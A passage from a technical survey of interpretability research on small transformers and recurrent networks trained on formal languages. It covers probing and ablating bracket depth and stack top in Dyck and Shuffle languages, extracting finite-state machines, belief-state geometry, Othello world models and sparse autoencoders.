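A single-layer transformer can do this. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, gave a construction that counts with uniform attention, much like the first layer in Wen and colleagues' construction, but separately for each bracket type. Each count is the depth divided by the length of the string so far, which is positive whenever the depth is. They also found uniform attention in a trained network that generalised well on Shuffle-2, and the outputs of its attention layer correlated with the ratio of depth to length at about 0.99.

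Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, probed for the depths themselves. They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. At each position, the network had to give the complete set of valid next tokens. Tiwari and colleagues treated each bracket type as a separate stack and fitted a separate probe for its depth, using the output of the network's last layer. Even the linear probes did well, while the control probes stayed near chance. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists some of the linear probes' selectivities:

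| Language | Stack probed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8 |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7 |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6 |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8 |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the rise with k occurs because the probing task gets easier. In Dyck-1 the depth changes at every token, whereas in Shuffle-6 the depth of any one type changes on average once every six tokens. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that networks represent depth better when there are more types to track.

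Tiwari and colleagues also tried their probes on a network they had compiled with Tracr from a program for Dyck-1, so its mechanism was known. The probes recovered depth there too. Because the method can find depth in a network built to track it, a failure on a trained network would have been more informative.

The term "stack representation" slightly overstates what these probes can show. Each stack in Shuffle-k holds only one type of bracket, so its height describes it completely, and a counter would work equally well. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the networks learn counter-like structures, but do not claim that the networks use them.

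### Depth, distance and stack top in nested brackets

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a variable is used, as well as whether it is present, in a language where the order of the brackets matters. They trained two-layer, one-head networks on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18. Long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, was above 99.8% on all four harder languages.

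They probed the final layer's output for depth, stack top and distance, which is the number of steps between two tokens in the parse tree. The distance probe is a matrix B, trained so that the length of Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ approximates the distance between tokens i and j.

The stack-top probe was right every time, even on strings that were longer or more deeply nested than those used to fit it. The other probes were less accurate. For Dyck-(20,10), the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, and the distance probe's had a correlation of 0.35. R² compares a probe's errors with those of always guessing the average, and is negative if the probe does worse. It was 0.44 for depth and −0.17 for distance. The distance probe captured something about which tokens were further apart, but calling distance "decodable" overstates the result. Depth was easier to decode in the harder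 languages, where R² was between 0.71 and 0.89.

To test for use, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found. If P projects a vector onto those directions, the ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − Ph.

Ablating depth did not reduce long-distance accuracy in the harder languages. For distance, the team removed between 2 and 64 of the 64 dimensions and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. Removing two, four or eight dimensions along the distance probe lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing random subspaces of those sizes lowered it by about 20, 30 and 49 points. Removing 16 dimensions along the probe lowered accuracy by 32 points, with very large variation, but random removal still lowered it more.

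The attention head in the second layer mattered far more. When the network had to predict a closing bracket, this head put about 98% or more of its attention on the stack top. Wen and colleagues had shown that this stack-like pattern is unnecessary, but it emerged here. Sharma and colleagues then masked the connection to the stack top by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which forces its weight to zero. Long-distance accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.967 on average. Masking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

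The contrast with random connections looks more dramatic than it is, because a head that gives one position 98% of its attention has almost none left to lose elsewhere. A more telling comparison is with blind guessing:

| Language | Accuracy before masking | Accuracy after masking | Guessing among the bracket types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
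| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

In each language, the masked network did about as well as a predictor given the information that a closing bracket is due, but not which type. The network seems to have had no source of information about the type other than what was masked.

Activation patching gave consistent results. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases in which this led the network to predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. At the position of the prediction, copying activations had no effect at any point before the second layer's attention, but copying them just after it restored the right answer every time. They acknowledge that the perfect recovery follows from the architecture, since everything after that point depends only on the restored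 activations. The lack of any earlier recovery is more informative, because it means that the type reaches the position of the prediction through the second layer's attention.

One network trained from a different random start reached similar accuracy with the specialised head in its first layer instead. The layer where an intervention works can therefore differ between networks trained on the same language.

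### Depth as an address

These networks may still use depth. The head in the second layer has to find the top of the stack among dozens of brackets, and it could use depth to do this. After `([]{}`, for example, the depth is 1, and the bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket at depth 1, which is the `(` at the start.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by interfering with the head's queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines how much attention each position receives. They removed the directions in the queries and keys that correspond to those found by the probes, then recomputed the attention. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions reduced the attention on the stack top, originally 0.98, by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also disrupted the attention severely. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry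 that the probes detect. However, they give no comparison with removing random directions, and removing 32 of 64 dimensions would probably disrupt the attention somewhat whatever those dimensions encoded.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) provide independent support in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained almost identical networks on Dyck-(20,10), with two layers, one head per layer and a width of 32. The first layer attended broadly and computed the depth at each position. The second used the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The networks' mistakes on strings nested more deeply than the training strings fitted this account. The head often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, which is the error one would expect because the queries and keys encoded the parity of the depth especially clearly.

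This evidence comes mostly from low-dimensional pictures of the activations, and Friedman and colleagues show how such pictures can mislead. They ran a network with its queries and keys reduced to their four strongest dimensions. The reduced network made nearly the same predictions as the full one on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. But it often disagreed with the full network on unfamiliar patterns, where the full network was still almost perfect. The strongest dimensions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, while the full network relied on finer ones to generalise.

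Ablating depth may have almost no effect because the ablation comes too late. The probes read the output of the final layer, after the attention has already retrieved the bracket type, so removing depth there would leave the answer intact even if the attention had depended on it.

### A test with templated English

Sharma and colleagues repeated part of the study with subject–verb agreement. They trained networks of the same design on sentences built from a template, with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing distracting nouns, and a final marker for the verb. The task was to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, which in "the key to the cabinets" depends on "key", not "cabinets". Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.4% however many distracting nouns there were.

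In three of the four networks, masking the connection from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy by about 50 points, to chance. The fourth also carried some of the information through its first layer and failed only when the team masked both layers. Patching again showed that the decisive information arrived through the second layer's attention.

The test offers less support for the claim that networks hold variables they do not use. A probe could read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, but that number determines the answer, so the network must use it. A second probe, for the number of distracting nouns, failed badly on sentences unlike those used to fit it. That failure means the variable could not be read reliably, and is little evidence about whether the network uses it. Sharma and colleagues call this a "templated natural language setting" because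 the template removes the redundant clues in ordinary English, so that the network has to retrieve the subject through attention. The result shows that the mechanism can appear with English grammar, but not that models trained on ordinary text rely on it.

### Removing depth from a counting network

Singh ran an ablation with the opposite outcome. The networks closely followed those of Tiwari and colleagues, with one layer and four heads, and they predicted the valid next tokens of Shuffle-k perfectly on held-out strings. Singh trained a linear probe to classify the depth of one bracket type. Such a probe has a row of weights for each possible depth, and Singh extracted from these rows the single direction w to which the probe's scores respond most strongly, known as the top singular vector. The ablation was

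h′ = h − α(w · h)w,

with the strength α rising in steps from 0 to 1.

At full strength, the share of strings the network handled correctly fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the representation of depth is causally necessary for the network's performance.

The measure exaggerates the damage somewhat, because it counts a whole string as wrong if any single prediction is wrong. A network that was right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 7% of 25-token strings completely right. In Singh's results, accuracy falls much less per position than per string, but the contrast with random directions is clear on both measures.

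Singh edited only the final activations, immediately before the decoder, the linear layer that turns them into predictions. Nothing else in the network ran again. We can therefore work out what the ablation does. The decoder scores closing bracket i by computing uᵢ · h + cᵢ, with learned weights uᵢ and a constant cᵢ, and it accepts the bracket if the score is above zero. At full strength, the ablation changes this score by

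−(w · h)(uᵢ · w).

The effect depends on how large the activations' component along w is and on how closely w aligns with the decoder's weights. Close alignment is unsurprising because the decoder learned to distinguish zero depth from positive depth, and the probe learned from the same activations to distinguish depths. A random direction in 64 dimensions usually aligns only weakly with either.

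### Why both results can hold

The two studies' results are probably compatible, even though ablating depth was harmless in one and severely damaging in the other. Neither Singh nor Sharma and colleagues compared the two settings, so this is an inference from the tasks and study designs.

The main difference is in what the network has to predict. In Shuffle-k, the depth of each bracket type determines which closing brackets are valid, so the decoder needs some information about depth. For example, `)` is valid if and only if at least one round bracket is open. In a Dyck language, overall depth does not determine which closing bracket is valid. The prefixes `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after the first and `)` after the second.

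Depth partly determines which token can come next in Dyck-(20,10), because no bracket can close at depth 0 and none can open at depth 10. But long-distance accuracy covers only positions where a closing bracket comes next, so it doesn't measure whether the network can predict when closing is allowed. Friedman and colleagues use the same kind of measure and check only which closing bracket the network assigns the highest probability. A network could therefore get a perfect score even if its final activations no longer encoded depth.

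The ablations also differ in what the network still has to compute afterward. Singh removed depth just before the one step that needs it. In the Dyck networks, the step most likely to need depth is the search for the stack top, which finishes before the final activations are computed. The query and key test, which interfered with that search, did cause serious damage. On this reading, both kinds of network use depth, but the Dyck networks use it to find the answer rather than to produce it.

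Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by scoring the Dyck networks on whether they allow a closing bracket at depth 0 or an opening bracket at the maximum depth. If the explanation is right, ablating depth from the final activations should make these predictions worse without affecting the choice of bracket type.

### What an ablation removes

Both studies also assume that an ablation removes the variable it targets. Jiang checked this by fitting a new probe after the ablation. For example, in a transformer trained to output the current depth of a Dyck string, a first-layer probe had perfect accuracy before the ablation, and so did a new probe fitted afterwards. Across three tasks and several architectures, removing one direction hardly ever reduced what a new probe could read.

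The reason is that a network can store the same variable more than once. Suppose it stores a variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network also reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it reads the second copy instead, it performs as well as before despite depending completely on y. On the Dyck task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by almost a third, while the new probe's accuracy did not fall. A large drop therefore shows that the network depends on a particular direction, but a small drop does not show that it can do without the variable.

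The decoder's weights were fixed, so it could not have switched to a second encoding of depth even if one existed. This weakens Singh's suggestion that the sharp collapse means there are no other encodings. The definition of Shuffle-k already made clear that the network needs information about depth. The experiment adds that the decoder reads this information largely from the direction the probe found.

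The same problem affects Sharma and colleagues' ablations. Removing the direction that their probe had found for the stack top did far less damage than masking the attention, which they took as a sign that the network uses the stack top in its attention rather than in its activations. But the output layer can learn the bracket type only from the final activations, so the information must be there, and the network must use it. The ablation probably left most of it in place. The small drops they found for depth and distance could have the same cause.

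To address this, Jiang fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang then compares the resulting damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. In two pretrained models that Jiang had adapted to such tasks, removing the probe directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the random subspaces reduced it by less than 0.03. Variables that had seemed unimportant under the simpler test turned out to matter a great deal. Jiang also found that a variable was easiest to read several layers above the layer where ablating a single direction did the most damage. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a variable encoded in some other way could remain.

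Removing more directions has a cost, because it can also destroy other variables. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. They trained separate probes to judge each intervention. Completeness, C, is how thoroughly it changes the target variable, and selectivity, S, is how little it disturbs another one. (This is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which describes a probe.) They define reliability as the harmonic mean,

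R = 2CS / (C + S),

which is low if either part is low. No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that erase a variable, including the repeated removal that Jiang uses, were far less reliable than methods that change it to a different value, for instance from singular to plural.

For both brackets and program states, exact rules give the correct labels, but researchers need interventions to test whether the network uses the variables they describe, and the result depends on where and how they intervene. The rules also determine what effect changing a variable should have. In a Shuffle-2 network, raising the depth of round brackets from 0 to 1 should make `)` valid and have no effect on `]`. An edit with exactly this effect is better evidence that the network uses the variable than a general loss of accuracy. Singh suggests making such edits in the middle of a network and letting the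 remaining layers run, which would also show whether later computation depends on the variable.

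## Recovering the states of automata, hidden Markov processes and board games

Depth and stack top are variables that a researcher chooses in advance. For a regular language, the researcher can look for a more complete description that includes every state the network distinguishes and how each symbol moves it from one state to the next. If the network has learned the language, the result should be a finite-state machine that matches the true one.

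### Extracting a finite-state machine

The early work used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the state vector, at each step. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) grouped similar state vectors and treated each group as one state of a machine. Their method divides the range of each number into equal intervals, so the possible vectors fall into a grid of cells. Beginning at the starting cell, it feeds in symbols and records which cells the network reaches, until it finds no new ones. They found that they could extract several different machines from one network. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the length of the state vector, so a vector of 50 numbers with two intervals each gives about 10¹⁵ cells.

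The usual benchmark for such methods is the Tomita grammars, seven regular languages over the symbols 0 and 1. One contains only strings of 1s, and another contains every string without three 0s in a row. None needs more than five states. The language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs four, one for each combination of odd and even counts.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided the grid by using L*, an older algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, requests a string that it gets wrong. The network can answer the first kind by accepting or rejecting the string. It can't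 answer the second kind directly, so the team approximated the answer:

1. L* makes membership queries until it can propose a machine that fits all the answers. It always proposes the smallest one.
2. A second machine comes from the network's state vectors. At first, a single region covers all of them, and each region counts as one state.
3. The algorithm explores the two machines in parallel and looks for strings on which they disagree.
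4. It runs the network on those strings. If the L* machine is wrong, it receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new machine. If the second machine is wrong, the algorithm splits one of its regions in two.
5. The process ends when the machines agree or time runs out.

Because the network's output decides every disagreement, each counterexample is genuine, and each state in the final machine corresponds to a difference in how the network processes actual strings. However, the two machines can agree and still differ from the network on some string the search never reached.

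The method recovered the correct machine for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and for 36 of them, the extracted machine matched the target language exactly. On networks trained on ten-state languages, the grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced machines with more than 60,000 states.

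### When the network has learned a different language

Some of the networks had perfect test scores but had not learned the intended language. One network made no errors on about 44,600 training strings of letters and balanced brackets. No finite-state machine can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, so the extracted machines handled nesting only up to some limit. Most counterexamples raised that limit by one. Near the end of extraction, the algorithm found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, they never found this error, and the extracted machine handled brackets nested only two deep.

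Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the algorithm found that the network accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @ sign. After about three minutes, L* produced a machine with 134 states that was nearly useless even on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small machine to describe.

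This problem affects every test in which only the data source is known. A method that returned the correct grammar of email addresses from this network would be wrong about the network, but a researcher who used the grammar as ground truth would score the method as fully correct. A network's errors are therefore useful for testing, because a good explanation should reproduce them.

Every regular language has a unique smallest deterministic finite automaton, so even extracting that automaton perfectly from a network shows only which strings the network accepts, not which of the possible mechanisms it uses.

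### Testing for a circuit that theory predicts

For some tasks, no small machine exists. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, trained transformers to add 1 to a binary number. The network reads n bits, most significant first, followed by a separator, and then writes the result in the same order. A finite-state machine would have to remember the whole number before it wrote anything, so the number of states it needs grows exponentially with n. A transformer needs far fewer parameters, and the proof of this supplies an explicit program. For each position k, the program computes three variables:

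- the input bit, bₖ
- the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right of position k are 1
- the output bit, which is the exclusive or of the other two

For example, the program turns 1011 into 1100:

| Position | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To test whether trained two-layer transformers follow this program, the team searched for one direction in the activations for each variable and ran interchange interventions along it. On 16-bit numbers, the best directions had interchange intervention accuracies of 0.98 for the input bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output bit, where chance is 0.5. These directions appeared in the order the program requires: the input bit after the first layer's attention, the carry after the first MLP and the output bit after the second. On an untrained network,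 all three scores were at chance.

Linear probes read each variable with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probes' directions gave scores of only 0.68 to 0.82. As in the bracket studies, the best direction for reading a variable differed from the best direction for controlling the network's behaviour.

The network fit its training examples perfectly by about step 1,800, when the scores for all three variables were still near chance. The scores rose above 0.95 between steps 12,500 and 18,600, as the network began to get new numbers right. Until then, it had answered the training examples correctly without the circuit.

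One of the controls is harder to interpret. When Lu and colleagues replaced the exclusive or in their hypothesis with "and", the output bit's score fell to 0.52, as it should for a wrong hypothesis, but the input bit's score stayed at 0.98. They take this as a sign that the test checks each variable independently. But by their own definition, the predicted effect of changing the input bit passes through the output rule, so a wrong rule should have lowered that score too. Some of the carry scores also depend on very few distinct inputs, because a carry reaches the first position in only two of the 65,536 16-bit numbers. The result is good evidence that one trained network can implement a predicted circuit, but it covers little more than one simple task.

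### Belief states

In all these tasks, the symbols read so far determine the correct state. A hidden Markov process, by contrast, moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, so an observer who sees only the tokens usually has to estimate the current state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats a cycle of three steps. In state S₀ it emits 0, in S₁ it emits 1, and in Sᵣ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability before returning to S₀. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state. After token x, the new belief state is

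η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x.

Suppose the first token is 1. S₀ never emits a 1. S₁ always does and then moves to Sᵣ, which contributes 1/3 to the new probability of Sᵣ. Sᵣ emits a 1 half the time and moves to S₀, which contributes 1/6 to S₀. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 1/3 for S₀, 0 for S₁ and 2/3 for Sᵣ. The same rule gives the other rows of this table:

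| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same next-token prediction but different beliefs. If the next token is 1, the probability of another 1 is 1/3 in the first row and 1/2 in the third. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs for later predictions.

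### Looking for beliefs in a transformer

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. For the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the ideal observer's beliefs from the transformer's residual stream, the vector of activations that every layer adds to.

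The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations where the points closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the team fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 can't be used to test whether a network represents beliefs or only next-token predictions, however. Its three next-token probabilities determine the belief through a linear formula, so any network that predicts well already has the information needed to recover it. A better test is a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The regression failed on every individual layer but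 succeeded on all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs correlated much more strongly with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

The beliefs may have been missing from the final layer because that layer does not need to preserve distinctions that do not affect the next token. A researcher who examined only that layer would have concluded that the network did not track the beliefs.

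Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with handwritten weights that does this task perfectly without encoding beliefs linearly. The linear encoding is therefore something training produces, like the stack-like attention in some bracket networks, and not something the task requires. They made no interventions, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

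### Several hidden processes at once

The number of possible hidden states grows quickly when a process has several independent parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five small processes. For each process, beliefs about its state vary in two dimensions. At every step, the five outputs together determined a single token from a vocabulary of 432, and the token's label did not show that it had parts.

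A network could track the five processes jointly, with a probability for every combination of their states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the probabilities must sum to one, so this takes 242 dimensions. The network could instead track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. When the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint probabilities.

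The trained transformers tracked the processes separately. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The result also held in networks 480 dimensions wide, which had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation. The processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, which had 14 dimensions in total when measured one at a time and 12 when measured together, so they shared few directions.

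The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one about none, but an observer can't tell which kind a given token is. This links the beliefs about different processes, so tracking them separately now makes predictions worse. At every noise level, the networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more.

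Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separating the world into parts. A simpler possible explanation is that the network learns the individual processes first because they are easier to learn than the correlations between them. As with Mess3, each belief in these experiments corresponds exactly to a prediction about part of the next token, so the experiments can show how a network arranges several predictions, but not whether it keeps information beyond them.

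### Changing a belief

If a direction in the activations encodes a belief, moving the activations along it should change every prediction that depends on the belief by the amount that probability theory requires. Mohammadpour and Franke tested this in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (September 2026). Their data were groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, was plus or minus with equal probability, and each of the other two, the children, matched it with probability p.

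With p = 0.8, if one child is plus, the odds are 4 to 1 that the parent is plus. A second plus child raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, but if the second child is minus, they return to even. Each plus child adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds, and each minus child subtracts λ.

There were three contexts, each with its own six symbols and its own value of p. In one context, the network was never trained to predict the parent after both children, so it had to make that prediction by applying what it had learned in the other two contexts. All 45 networks in the study did this approximately, with only 4,051 parameters each. Their predictions were less accurate in the held-out cases than elsewhere, but far better than a random baseline.

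The networks used an unexpected method, in which a single attention head averaged the tokens seen so far. The average of two plus children points in the same direction as one plus child, so the belief direction encoded only whether the evidence favoured plus, favoured minus or was balanced. The final layer normalisation supplied the amount of evidence. After two children, the activations were smaller overall, so normalisation scaled them up more and increased the log-odds. In the held-out context, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, which explains why the networks' log-odds there fell short of 2λ.

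Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activations along the belief direction and measured the predictions for the parent and the remaining child. If p is 0.8 and the probability of a plus parent rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of a plus child should rise from 0.5 to 0.68 under Bayes' rule. The two predictions moved together closely, consistent with the rule.

The intervention shows what causes the network's predictions, but not that the network has learned the causal relationships in the data. The tokens would appear with exactly the same frequencies if one child caused the parent and the parent caused the other child. Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish these two senses of causality and acknowledge that no network could recover the parent's precise causal role from this data.

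### Othello and the choice of labels

Board games have far more states than these processes, but a program can still compute the correct state after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each move was a token for a square, and the network received no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, the team trained a second network on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The second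 network's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25% when trained on the untrained network, so these probes were not simply working out the board from the moves on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

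Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | non-linear | 98.7% |
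| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Colour is therefore an exclusive or of two variables, which a linear probe can't compute. The relative labels also suit the task better, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

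Both teams confirmed that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The average was just as low for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

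The first team's non-linear probe had therefore found a variable that the network uses, but their conclusion about its form depended on their choice of labels. The rules of Othello determine the state of the board exactly, but not how a network represents it. A linear probe on a formal language can likewise fail because its labels, though correct, don't match the network's representation. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network in this way.

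The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have simpler rules for late positions, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions at this stage, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

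### Whether the states are coherent

Othello networks are a standard example in the debate over whether language models contain world models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, which preserves the world's structure. It treats training on Othello as support for the idea that language models can have one. If the mapping preserves structure, two games that reach the same position should leave the network in equivalent states. A probe that reads most squares correctly tests that equivalence only indirectly.

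Predicting legal moves is weak evidence too. A Connect Four column holds six discs, so a predictor that ignored the board would still predict a legal move for each of the first six turns.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two sequences s₁ and s₂ are equivalent under a language L if, for every continuation x,

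s₁x ∈ L if and only if s₂x ∈ L.

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its sequences fall into a finite number of equivalence classes. Each class corresponds to one state of the smallest machine for the language. Researchers can therefore check a network's states from its behaviour, without a probe. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states, it should recognise the continuations valid after only one of them (distinction). Recall is the share of these continuations that the network recognises, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

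They applied the test to networks trained on Othello:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect world model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games came close to perfect, while the one trained on championship games did no better at compression than an untrained network. Yet Li and colleagues' championship network predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and their non-linear probes correctly identified the state of more than 90% of the board's squares. The best layer's error rate of 9.4% still means about six wrong squares per board, enough to change which moves are legal.

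The amount of training data may explain part of the gap, since Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games and more than 20 million random ones. But the two networks also had different things to learn. Experts avoid bad legal moves, so a good predictor of expert play should give those moves a low probability. The order of earlier moves may also carry information about the players, which would give a good predictor reason to treat two games differently even when they reach the same board. Vafa and colleagues' score measures how closely the network follows the rules, which are only part of what produces championship games, whereas the random games come entirely from the rules and a random choice of moves.

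## Sparse autoencoders tested on grammars, games and planted features

A probe can find only the variables that a researcher thinks to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels, and the researcher then works out what they mean. Grammars and board games give researchers a partial list of true features to check these against. The list is complete for artificial activations, which researchers build from directions they choose.

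### Two ways to enforce sparsity

For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = ReLU(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of the decoder matrix D are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², but this alone would not make z sparse.

One remedy is to add an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the latents:

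loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|).

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and pushes the active ones below the values that would reconstruct h best. The top-k method has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. With k = 2, the latents (3.0, 0.4, 1.2, 0.9) become (3.0, 0, 1.2, 0). Two popular variants are BatchTopK, which enforces the limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold.

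To say that an SAE has recovered a true feature can mean several things:

- **Correlation:** a latent is active when a known variable has a certain value, such as a nesting depth above ten.
- **Direction:** a decoder direction matches one that the researcher planted. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- **Causal effect:** changing the latent changes the network's output in the way the feature's supposed role predicts.

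### Latents that match a grammar

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on three PCFGs. The first was Dyck-2. The second, Expr, consisted of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its one, two or three operands. It had ten digits and nine operators. The third was a fragment of English with simple subject–verb–object sentences and six parts of speech, each with ten words. The networks had two layers, four attention heads and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid.

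Anyone generating an Expr string has to know how many more expressions it needs. This count starts at 1, and a token that takes n operands changes it by n − 1:

| Token | Change | Expressions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 |
| two-operand operator | +1 | 2 |
| one-operand operator | 0 | 2 |
| `3` | −1 | 1 |
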